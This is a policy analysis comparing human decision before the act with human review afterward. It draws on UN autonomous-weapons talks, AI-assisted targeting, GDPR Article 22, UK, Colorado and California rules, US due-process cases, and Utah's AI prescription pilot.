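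Even states that accepted the words "judgement and control" disagreed about what they meant. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, paragraph 36 is close to the American directive, and a commander could satisfy it without deciding on any individual target.

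A five-day conference in November had to decide what to do with the draft. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and by Friday evening the negotiators had run past their deadline and were considering a non-binding deal (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). They finished on the morning of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

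The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) describes the result more favourably, as an agreement to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft the text, and states have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Both descriptions are fair, but any one state can block the final text, so a binding rule on human control within two years seems unlikely.

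| Text | What a person must decide | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Whether to develop, field and activate the weapon; not necessarily each target | US department policy |
| Experts' draft for the UN talks (2026) | Unsettled; the text requires "human judgement and control" | None so far |
| ICRC proposals | Whether to activate a weapon, within strict limits; weapons triggered by people banned | None |
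| US-China statement (2024) | Whether to use nuclear weapons | Political commitment |
| Section 1638 (2024) | Positive human actions to carry out a president's nuclear decision | Statement of policy in a US statute |

### A thousand targets in a day

These arguments mostly concern weapons that fire without a person's approval. The ICRC's legal paper expressly leaves out decision-support systems, the software that helps people choose targets. CSIS notes that it would take a new definition to treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. With decision-support software, a person may formally decide on every strike beforehand, but how much that person contributes is an open question.

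Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, belongs to this class. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but people may have had much longer to decide on each one. Twenty teams working in parallel around the clock would have had almost half an hour per target, and planners may have examined many of the sites before the war began. Judging how carefully people reviewed the targets would require knowing the number of reviewers and the history of the target list.

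The need for staff grows quickly with the number of targets. If a proper check takes one team two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day requires more than 80 teams working without a break. A commander with only 20 teams can strike fewer targets or shorten the checks, and a rule that requires only a human decision allows shorter checks. Critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Hurried reviewers may also be more likely to accept the software's proposals, which experiments on automation bias can test better than war reporting can.

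Slower decisions by people without software do not guarantee that only the intended people are killed either. Ramos (2026) argues for human judgment in *We Shot the Wrong People*, beginning with a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, but as the title indicates, soldiers also kill people they did not mean to kill. The useful comparison is between a person with the software and the same person without it, taking into account how many strikes each arrangement makes possible.

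### The school in Minab

One strike in the campaign killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The cause has not been established. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

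The language model's role is also unclear. Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike. If he is right that a human makes the final decision, a person made that decision before the school was hit.

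Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. Software works as intended when it accurately displays an old record, but the building that people approve as a target may have changed use since the record was made. Ines's case is similar, because an employee checks her route against an outdated map. More time would help such a reviewer only if she used it to get a newer image or ask someone who knows the place.

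The three alleged causes also call for different fixes, and a law that only requires a human decision would have addressed none of them. If the intelligence was old, the military would need to check the age of its records and refuse to strike on outdated ones. If warnings were ignored, somebody had caught the error but lacked the authority or the channel to stop the strike. If people relied too heavily on AI, the fixes would involve training, staffing and the way the software presents its proposals.

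### What review can do after a strike

Review comes too late for the people killed, but it can still establish what happened, help survivors and protect the next person on the target list, as an older mistake shows. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade instead of a Yugoslav arms agency, killing three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that databases still placed the embassy at its old address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. Officials' checks of the target had failed, partly because they relied on the same outdated records.

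The United States paid $4.5 million to the bereaved and injured and later agreed to pay $28 million for the building, though the money could not reverse the decision. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the government began correcting its databases of sites that must not be hit, which could prevent a repeat.

Unlike China, most victims cannot demand an explanation. After a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, seven of them children, the military at first said it had stopped an imminent attack. It admitted the mistake a week after The New York Times published an investigation. US payments to civilians harmed in combat are generally voluntary, so survivors who ask for one have no decision they can appeal. Review on request is therefore weak even for survivors of lethal force, and an automatic investigation of every credible report of civilian deaths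 would serve them better.

Investigators need records. The experts' draft for the UN talks would require autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, and the ICRC wants to keep that requirement. The equivalent for a system like Maven would be a log of which image and which database entry supported each target, how old they were, what the software recommended, who approved the strike, and how long that took. An investigator who found one outdated entry could then search the log for every other target based on records from the same batch.

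The search has to be fast. If investigators need three days to trace an error and the campaign continues at 1,000 targets a day, the military will have struck 3,000 more targets by then, some of them perhaps on the same bad data. Commanders could reduce that risk by suspending all strikes that rely on the suspect records as soon as a credible report arrives, just as suspensive effect puts a decision against a courier on hold during an appeal. Without published findings on Minab, nobody outside the US government can check whether commanders did this after the school was hit, or whether anyone has since corrected the records.

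## The case for automated decisions with a right to human review

Most automated decisions are easier to undo than a missile strike. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it three days later, and the applicant may have lost only that time. People who favour human review on request usually have decisions like this in mind. They want companies to let software decide, tell people the result, and save human effort for disputed cases.

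### Where to spend human attention

Suppose a platform's software proposes 10,000 suspensions in a year, 500 of them wrong, and the platform has 500 hours of staff time to check the proposals. If employees have to decide on every suspension before it takes effect, they have three minutes per file, and one file in twenty contains an error.

Now suppose the software suspends couriers by itself and 1,000 of them contest their suspensions, including 300 of the 500 it wrongly suspended and 700 of the other 9,500. Reviewers have half an hour for each contested file, ten times as long as before. Three in ten of these files contain an error, six times the rate among all 10,000.

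This works only because wronged couriers in the example contest their suspensions far more often than the rest (60% against about 7%). If a tenth of each group contested, the reviewers would again find an error in one file in twenty, and 450 wronged couriers would never have their cases reviewed. Even at the 60% rate, 200 wronged couriers stay suspended however carefully the reviewers work. The argument therefore depends on how often wronged people contest decisions in practice.

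A second advantage is that the people affected can decide which errors matter. If software wrongly refuses a €3 refund, ten minutes of an employee's time costs more than the refund, and most customers would rather forget it. A legislator who requires a person to make the important decisions has to list them in advance, and the list will miss some. A right to contest lets a customer for whom €3 is a lot of money object, although she may also have the least time to do so.

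### What the affected person knows

Ines knows about the closed bridge, and the platform's employee does not. Contesting a decision can therefore correct errors that an employee rechecking the same file would miss, even with care and plenty of time.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), two American law professors, make the fullest case for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI*. They model it on due process, the US constitutional principle that the state must treat people fairly, usually by hearing them, when it takes away their liberty or property. American proposals at the time focused on rules for designing and auditing systems. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right in addition to these rules.

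They sort possible designs along two axes. The first runs from precise rules to open standards. For example, a law might require a company to answer a complaint within 30 days, or only within a reasonable time. The second runs from designs that concentrate on procedure to ones that also give people substantive rights. A hearing would not help Ines much if the platform's terms let it suspend anybody for any reason, because the reviewer could agree with everything she says about the bridge and still uphold the suspension. She also needs a rule about what makes a suspension wrong.

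American credit-card disputes show how detailed a right to contest can be. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. In the meantime, the cardholder may withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not report her as delinquent for doing so. This is a form of *suspensive effect*, and it gives the company, rather than the customer, a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

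Appeals also produce reasons and a record. To answer Ines, somebody has to write down why the platform suspended her, and she can then point to the part that is false. If ten couriers mention the same bridge in a week, their complaints show where the map is out of date, which ten silent approvals by an employee would not do. The platform still needs someone to read the complaints together.

### Doubts about a right to a human

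In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), another American law professor, examines four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy across the whole population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the demand that the state's decisions be reasoned and individual, and harm to third parties. In Huq's view, none of them supports a general right to a human decision. Huq would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

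This is a serious problem for laws that require a prior human decision, but it also affects review on request. If a bank's model predicts defaults better than its loan officers do, an officer who reviews a refusal using the same file may well replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

The best reply is that a good challenge gives the officer a reason to depart from the model, rather than asking the officer to repeat the prediction. For example, an applicant might point out that her file lists a debt she paid off two years ago. Another applicant might have no new facts but think that an estimated default risk of 30% is too high. She may be right, perhaps because the model systematically misjudges people with short credit histories, but the officer can't discover that from one file. Review on request is therefore most effective against factual errors about a particular person, and much less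 effective against a model that is wrong about a whole group.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR begins by limiting automated decisions. It also contains a right to have a human review them, which is how people often describe the article.

The first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a *solely automated decision*, one in which no person had a meaningful part, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or locking a courier's account would normally qualify, unlike showing someone an advertisement for shoes.

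The second paragraph lists three exceptions. A company may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A further paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, even where an exception applies.

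The third paragraph contains the right of review. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the legislature must write the safeguards itself, and they may differ from these three.

If Ines's platform relied on its contract with her, she could therefore demand that a human re-examine the suspension. Article 12 gives the platform one month to tell her what it has done about the request, and two more if the matter is complex. Article 22 does not require the platform to restore her account while she waits. It also does not expressly entitle her to an explanation, which is mentioned only in recital 71, part of the law's statement of reasons.

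Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the first paragraph of Article 22 gives individuals a right to object or prohibits automated decisions. Under the first reading, a company may automate decisions until somebody objects. Under the second, it breaks the law as soon as it automates a significant decision outside the three exceptions. The EU's Court of Justice chose the second reading in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), describing the paragraph as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 therefore uses both forms of human involvement compared here. Outside the exceptions, a person must take a meaningful part before the decision takes effect. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the machine may decide, and the person affected can ask for human review.

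### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA told her only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that only the bank had made a decision.

The court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted. The applicant could not then use her rights against SCHUFA, which had the information, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

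The ruling makes it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by putting a clerk at the end of the process, but it leaves the applicant dealing with two organisations. SCHUFA made the score and can correct it, but the bank decides whether to lend, so a successful contest at SCHUFA helps her only if the bank then looks at her application again. The court also left "strongly" undefined, so national courts have to decide how often a bank must depart from low scores before the decision becomes its own.

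A second judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), gave people much of the right to an explanation that Article 22 leaves out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check rated her credit as too poor. In February 2025 the court held that the GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, entitles people to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula does not meet this standard, but telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result may be enough.

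An explanation of that last kind would suit Ines. If the platform told her that the software would not have flagged her trips had they been two kilometres shorter, she would think of the bridge at once. The court connected explaining a decision with contesting it because a person who does not know the grounds for a decision can hardly challenge it. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests of both sides. This prevents the company from simply refusing, though it could add months to a case about a €10 contract.

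### The Commission's rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that companies may make such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. It would keep those exceptions and the safeguards in the article's third paragraph.

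The more important change is to the contract exception. Data protection authorities have read "necessary" strictly, so a company has trouble relying on the exception if it has a workable, less intrusive alternative, such as a human decision. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it. Ines's platform would no longer have to explain why an employee couldn't decide on suspensions. It would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and Ines would keep her right to contest it.

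Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, resisted part of this. The campaign group EDRi welcomed the Council's first draft, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the structure of Article 22 among the parts of the GDPR that the draft appeared to leave alone. By April the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, had written a second draft. It said in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that this draft "preserves the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

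According to the same note, recital 38 gives the Commission much of what it wanted by allowing a decision to count as necessary for a contract even when solely automated processing is not the only way to take it. A recital guides courts in interpreting a law but does not bind companies by itself, so the April compromise would have kept the prohibition in the article while encouraging judges to read its widest exception more generously. If the courts followed the recital, a courier would notice little difference between the compromise and the Commission's version.

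Negotiators redrafted the text several more times before national ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, so the wording on Article 22 may have changed again since April. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 179-page mandate covering topics from cookies to cyberattack reporting. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although the German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

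Parliament must adopt its own position before talks between the two institutions can begin, and Rudl expects it to do so in February. In June, a draft report from two of its committees largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies as the Court of Justice has interpreted it.

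### Britain changes the default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which make automation lawful by default for most decisions.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without *meaningful human involvement*. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B keeps a restriction on sensitive data, which a company can use in a significant automated decision only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is a substantial public interest. It also bars automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis.

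For every other significant decision, a company needs only the safeguards in Article 22C and an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Those safeguards require it to give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the responsible minister add safeguards by regulation and specify what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

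A British platform that wanted software to suspend couriers would therefore not have to find an exception first, whereas a competitor in the EU would. But the British safeguards apply more evenly, because they cover automated decisions that a statute authorises, while the EU leaves the safeguards for those decisions to each legislature. British law is the clearest legislative expression of the argument for review on request, since it lets software decide unless the data are sensitive, and it always lets the person affected ask for a human.

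The safeguards in the British articles and Article 22 apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an employee studies Ines's file properly, trusts the map and wrongly approves the suspension, these provisions give Ines no right to contest it. She would have had that right if software had suspended her without human involvement. SCHUFA reduces this problem in the EU when the employee draws strongly on a score, but a platform that can show real deliberation still falls outside Article 22. The Platform Work Directive avoids the problem by also granting review of decisions that software only supported.

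### Colorado starts again

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, an AI act passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems. It would also have let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then repealed it before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

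The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments, and keeps mostly notice, correction of data and review on request in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

Its most unusual feature is that, within those areas, it also covers decisions that software did not make alone. It is enough that the software's output "materially influences" the decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Suppose a tenant, Dana, applies for a flat in Denver. Screening software gives her a low score, and the letting agent reads her application, hesitates and turns her down. Dana can still ask for a review, even though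 a human made the decision and may have thought about it carefully.

This removes the perverse result in the British and EU rules, and Dana no longer has to argue about whether the agent's involvement was meaningful. But the landlord could still argue that the agent would have refused her anyway because of her income, so the score did not affect the outcome. Dana has no easy way to disprove that. The state's attorney general may adopt presumptions and examples to clarify the test. It would help Dana a good deal if one of them presumed that a recommendation had an effect whenever the agent followed it.

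Another gap in the act is that it does not cover tools that an individual uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If such a tool left a landlord's letter of recommendation out of its summary of Dana's application, the omission could have as much effect as a low score.

### What Dana would get

The landlord must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such software, and a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal, it has 30 days to send Dana a plain description of the decision and the software's role, a simple way to ask for more information, and an explanation of her rights. If the agent refuses her on 1 February, this information can arrive as late as 3 March, when somebody else may already be living in the flat.

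She can correct facts in her data, but she has no right to have opinions, predictions or scores corrected. That follows the distinction that Huq's argument suggests, since she can show that an eviction record belongs to another person with her name but can't easily show that a risk estimate is wrong. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines in some detail. The reviewer must:

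- have the authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the task;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This describes a useful reviewer better than anything in Article 22 does. The duty to consider primary evidence is particularly valuable, because a reviewer who reads only the screening report will repeat its mistakes. In Dana's case, the primary evidence would include the court record of the eviction. But the act lets the person who refused her conduct the review, sets no deadline for it, and does not make the landlord hold the flat in the meantime.

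The landlord has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which the act doesn't define. The notices and the right to correct data carry no such limit. The 2024 act required human review if it was technically feasible, which it nearly always is, since somebody can read the file. The new wording lets a company weigh the cost. A landlord with 60 flats could hardly object to a few reviews a month, but a lender that refuses 200,000 applications a year might argue that reading every contested one would cost too much. If that argument were accepted, the right would be weakest where companies automate most. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, the day the act starts to apply, and could use them to limit the exception.

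If the landlord ignores Dana's request, she cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation if that seems possible, unless the company broke the rules knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the state's lawyers would need two fifths of one extra employee. With so little extra staff, the attorney general is unlikely to take up many individual complaints. Dana keeps any claims she has under other laws, such as Colorado's anti-discrimination act, but a mistaken eviction record is not in itself discrimination.

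Colorado's act exempts some of the decisions that people most want to contest. Most of its duties do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, which include health insurers, except when they act as employers. The act also treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms. It would not help Ines in Denver either. Its employment provisions cover only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which excludes self-employed couriers. It also exempts activities relating to technology for fraud prevention.

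### California lets the business choose

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, health care and work, including work by independent contractors. Suspending a worker counts as a significant decision, so a courier in Ines's position could benefit.

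People start with a right to opt out. A business must tell them in advance that it plans to use the technology, and if a person refuses, the business must decide about her some other way. In effect, she can demand a prior human decision for herself even if the business automates its decisions about everyone else.

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The business must also explain how to appeal and let the person submit information. Some decisions on hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are separately exempt from the opt-out, provided the software works for its purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

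The rules are narrower than Colorado's in that they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. This means that the business uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Dana's hesitant agent might meet that test, and California would then give Dana neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

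| Law | Decisions covered | When software may decide alone | Review for the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant and solely automated, including scores on which others draw strongly | Contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view, contest; a statute may set other safeguards |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | By default, with limits for sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention, contest |
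| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Listed areas, if software materially influences the decision | No general limit | Meaningful human review, as far as commercially reasonable |
| California's privacy rules | Listed areas, if software replaces or substantially replaces human decisions | Unless the person opts out, where the business must allow it | Human appeal, if the business offers it instead of the opt-out |

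California lets a business offer either a human decision through an opt-out or a human review on appeal. An opt-out would keep Ines earning until an employee had decided, while an appeal would let her explain the bridge after her income had stopped. Ines has no say in which she gets, and the business has a financial reason to favour appeals if few people use them.

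## The case for choosing by how reversible the harm is

California lets businesses choose between human decision before the act and human review on appeal. Legislators could instead make that choice for each kind of decision, based on how much harm an error does before somebody corrects it. On this view, a person should decide before the act if a wrong decision would do serious damage within days, or damage that no later remedy can repair, with lethal force as the extreme case. Review on appeal is enough if a payment or a new decision can repair the loss.

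The most developed version of this idea comes from US constitutional law, because American courts have had to decide when the hearing that due process usually requires must take place before the government acts.

### Welfare payments in New York

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). Twenty New Yorkers sued after officials stopped their welfare payments or threatened to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored the money the day after he filed his complaint, without deciding whether he was right.

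After the lawsuits began, New York City began requiring a caseworker to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor to agree, before the city proposed ending the payments. The recipient then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could add a written statement. If that official also agreed, the payments stopped at once. Only then could the recipient get a full hearing before an independent officer, with back pay if she won. The rules allowed about a month for the hearing and decision, but both sides agreed in court that the state did not keep to this limit.

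Up to three officials could therefore have considered a case before the money stopped, but the Court still found the procedure unconstitutional. Its main objection was that recipients could not speak to the official who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that most recipients lacked the education to argue effectively on paper. He added that they could not rely on the caseworker to present their side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them. By this standard, an employee who approves Ines's suspension without hearing from her gives her little protection.

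The hearing had to come first because a welfare recipient may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", whereas a dismissed official or a blacklisted contractor usually has something else to live on. Having to search for food and rent money also leaves the recipient less able to fight the decision. The delay therefore makes the error more harmful and less likely to be corrected.

New York argued that most people accept the end of their payments without a challenge, so stopping payments before a hearing means holding fewer hearings. The state would also rarely recover what it paid ineligible people while they waited for a hearing, because they had no money to repay it. The majority accepted that prior hearings would cost more, but thought quicker hearings and better use of staff could limit the cost. In dissent, Justice Hugo Black objected that the state would have to keep paying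 people who had defrauded it. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants for longer before paying them anything, so people who needed welfare just as badly as current recipients would wait longer for it.

*Goldberg*, which lawyers cite as the case for a hearing before termination, requires one only if the recipient wants it. The Court added in a footnote that a state can skip the preliminary hearing if it keeps paying until the full one. In the terms used here, the Court required review on request with suspensive effect.

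### Disability benefits

Six years later the Court allowed the government to stop paying benefits before a full hearing. George Eldridge received disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Court Hearing Not Required Before Cutting Off Disability Benefits*. In 1972 officials sent him a questionnaire, obtained medical reports and concluded that he had recovered. They told him why and let him reply in writing, then stopped his benefits. He could have a full hearing afterwards and would receive the missed payments if he won. According to a ruling published by the Social Security Administration, the trial court considered his interest in uninterrupted payments no different from that of the recipients in *Goldberg*.

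The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, set out three factors that courts still use:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an extra safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff that the safeguard would require.

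Disability benefits do not depend on poverty, so Powell reasoned that recipients would often have other income and that those without it could apply for welfare. He acknowledged that they might wait more than a year for a final decision. On the second factor, he thought an oral hearing was less valuable than in welfare cases because doctors' reports were more reliable than the witness accounts that often decided those cases. More hearings and more payments to people later found ineligible would also be expensive. He concluded that a hearing after the cut-off was enough.

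Brennan, now in dissent, wrote that because of the wait, Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Back pay would not return the house. Powell allowed for such cases by reasoning that a procedure has to suit most of the people it applies to, but this means some people will suffer exactly the harm *Goldberg* was meant to prevent.

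### A courier and a store card

The US Constitution's due process rules bind governments, so a delivery platform or a shop doesn't have to follow *Mathews*. Legislators can still use the *Mathews* factors to decide what to require of such businesses.

Ines earns about €350 a week and pays her rent out of it. Two weeks without work may mean missed rent, and back pay three months later won't cancel the late fees or bring back a flat she has lost. The risk of error is considerable because the map is out of date, and asking Ines would reduce it far more than a second look at the file. The burden on the platform is a short conversation and perhaps a few days of inflated fares. All three factors favour delaying the suspension until a person has heard from her.

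Tomas, a hypothetical shopper, applies at the till for a store card with a €500 limit, and the software refuses him. He pays with his bank card and loses a €20 discount. If the refusal was based on a debt he has already repaid, he can send proof and get the card the following week. Having a clerk check every refusal before it takes effect would slow the queue and prevent very little harm. Review on request is enough for Tomas, provided someone reads his proof.

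The result depends on what the applicant stands to lose, and the same credit file can lead to very different losses. If a lender used it to refuse him a mortgage two days before he had to complete a house purchase, a correct decision the following week might come too late. A law that sorted decisions by subject, with all credit decisions in one group and all employment decisions in another, would not account for these differences.

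### Dignity and guesswork

In 1976, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made the best-known criticism of *Mathews*, arguing that the Court had treated accuracy as the only purpose of a fair procedure. Under the second factor, a hearing that would never change the result has no value, even though the person may feel degraded by losing her income without a chance to speak. In *Goldberg*, the Court had at least mentioned the nation's commitment to people's dignity.

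A defender of the test could count dignity as part of the private interest, but a judge would then have to weigh it against the cost of hearing officers, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. It seems better to protect some of it without any weighing. Legislators could guarantee everybody, including Tomas, reasons and a chance to answer, and use the three factors only to decide whether the answer must come before the decision takes effect.

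The other main criticism is that nobody knows how often officials make mistakes. In *Mathews* the two sides disagreed about the rate. Hearing officers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that reached them on appeal, but only 3.3% of all decisions ended in a reversal. Neither figure shows how many people wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. Black had already complained in *Goldberg* that a balancing approach gives no indication of "what tomorrow's balance will be".

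Rough numbers are still enough to decide some cases. Suppose a check before the decision costs €10 and catches half the errors. If a wrong suspension costs a courier €1,500 that nobody repays, the check is worthwhile when more than one suspension in 75 is wrong. If the loss is only €300, the threshold is one in 15. At an error rate of 5%, the check is worthwhile if couriers lose €1,500 but not if they lose €300, so somebody ought to find out what they really lose. For Tomas's €20, the check would break even only if every refusal were wrong, so no plausible correction to the numbers would justify it.

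The platform holds most of the information needed for such estimates and has a financial interest in low ones. A legislator could ask the platform to have people re-examine a random sample of suspensions before the law lets it rely on later review.

### Letting an objection stop the decision

The choice between human decision before the act and human review afterward matters much less if people get advance notice and an objection delays the act until a person has ruled. If the software gives Ines seven days' notice of a suspension and she objects in time, she can explain about the bridge while she is still earning. The platform spends no staff time on couriers who accept their suspensions.

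New York's procedure already worked like this during the paper review, since the city could not stop payments until the senior official had decided. Congress later went further than *Mathews* required, and since 1983 it has let many disability recipients ask to keep receiving payments while they appeal a finding that they have recovered. If they lose, the government can ask for the money back. That discourages hopeless appeals, but it may also frighten people who are still disabled and can't afford to risk a large debt.

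People have to receive notice before a decision takes effect. If the message goes to an old email address, the seven days run out and Ines is in the same position as under ordinary review on request. For decisions as serious as the loss of subsistence income, a law could require a telephone call before the decision is carried out if the person has not replied.

Suspending a refusal doesn't help somebody who is asking for something new. If the shop suspends its refusal of Tomas, he still has no card. The shop would have to give him one provisionally, which is easy enough with a small credit limit. But a landlord who held a flat for every rejected applicant would keep other people waiting for it.

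The design also fails when waiting is dangerous. A footnote in *Goldberg* lists older cases in which the authorities could act first and hold a hearing later, including the seizure of spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins. If a passenger accuses a driver of assault, the platform should not let the driver carry more passengers for a week just because he has filed an objection. The platform can instead lock the account immediately and have a person review that decision within a day or two, without waiting for the driver to ask.

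Fraud is harder, because couriers who do pad their trips can object too. But Ines is also accused of fraud, so an exception for "suspected fraud" would remove her protection based on the output of the model that wrongly flagged her. The exception should depend on what could happen during the review. If padding brings in €10 a day, a two-week review could cost the platform €140, while a two-week suspension would cost Ines €700. The platform could hold back the disputed €10 a day and leave her account open. The exception should cover a thief who has taken over a courier's account and could empty it within the hour, even if the software gives both cases the same label.

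### Acne cream in three stages

The amount of human control can also change as evidence about the software accumulates. Utah is testing this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, the state approved software from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The details below come from the company's announcement, as relayed in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

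| Stage | What physicians do | Form of control | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Prior human decision | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Automatic review of every case | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or a side effect | Automatic review of a sample | None announced |

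Patients can message a physician at any time, but review on request would be a weak safeguard here. A patient who gets an unsuitable cream has received what she asked for, and she may not connect a rash with the software's mistake.

Utah chose the task with reversibility in mind. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy writes in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that "the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing we are" to test a risky use. Nolla's software may prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases, and it may not prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause serious birth defects.

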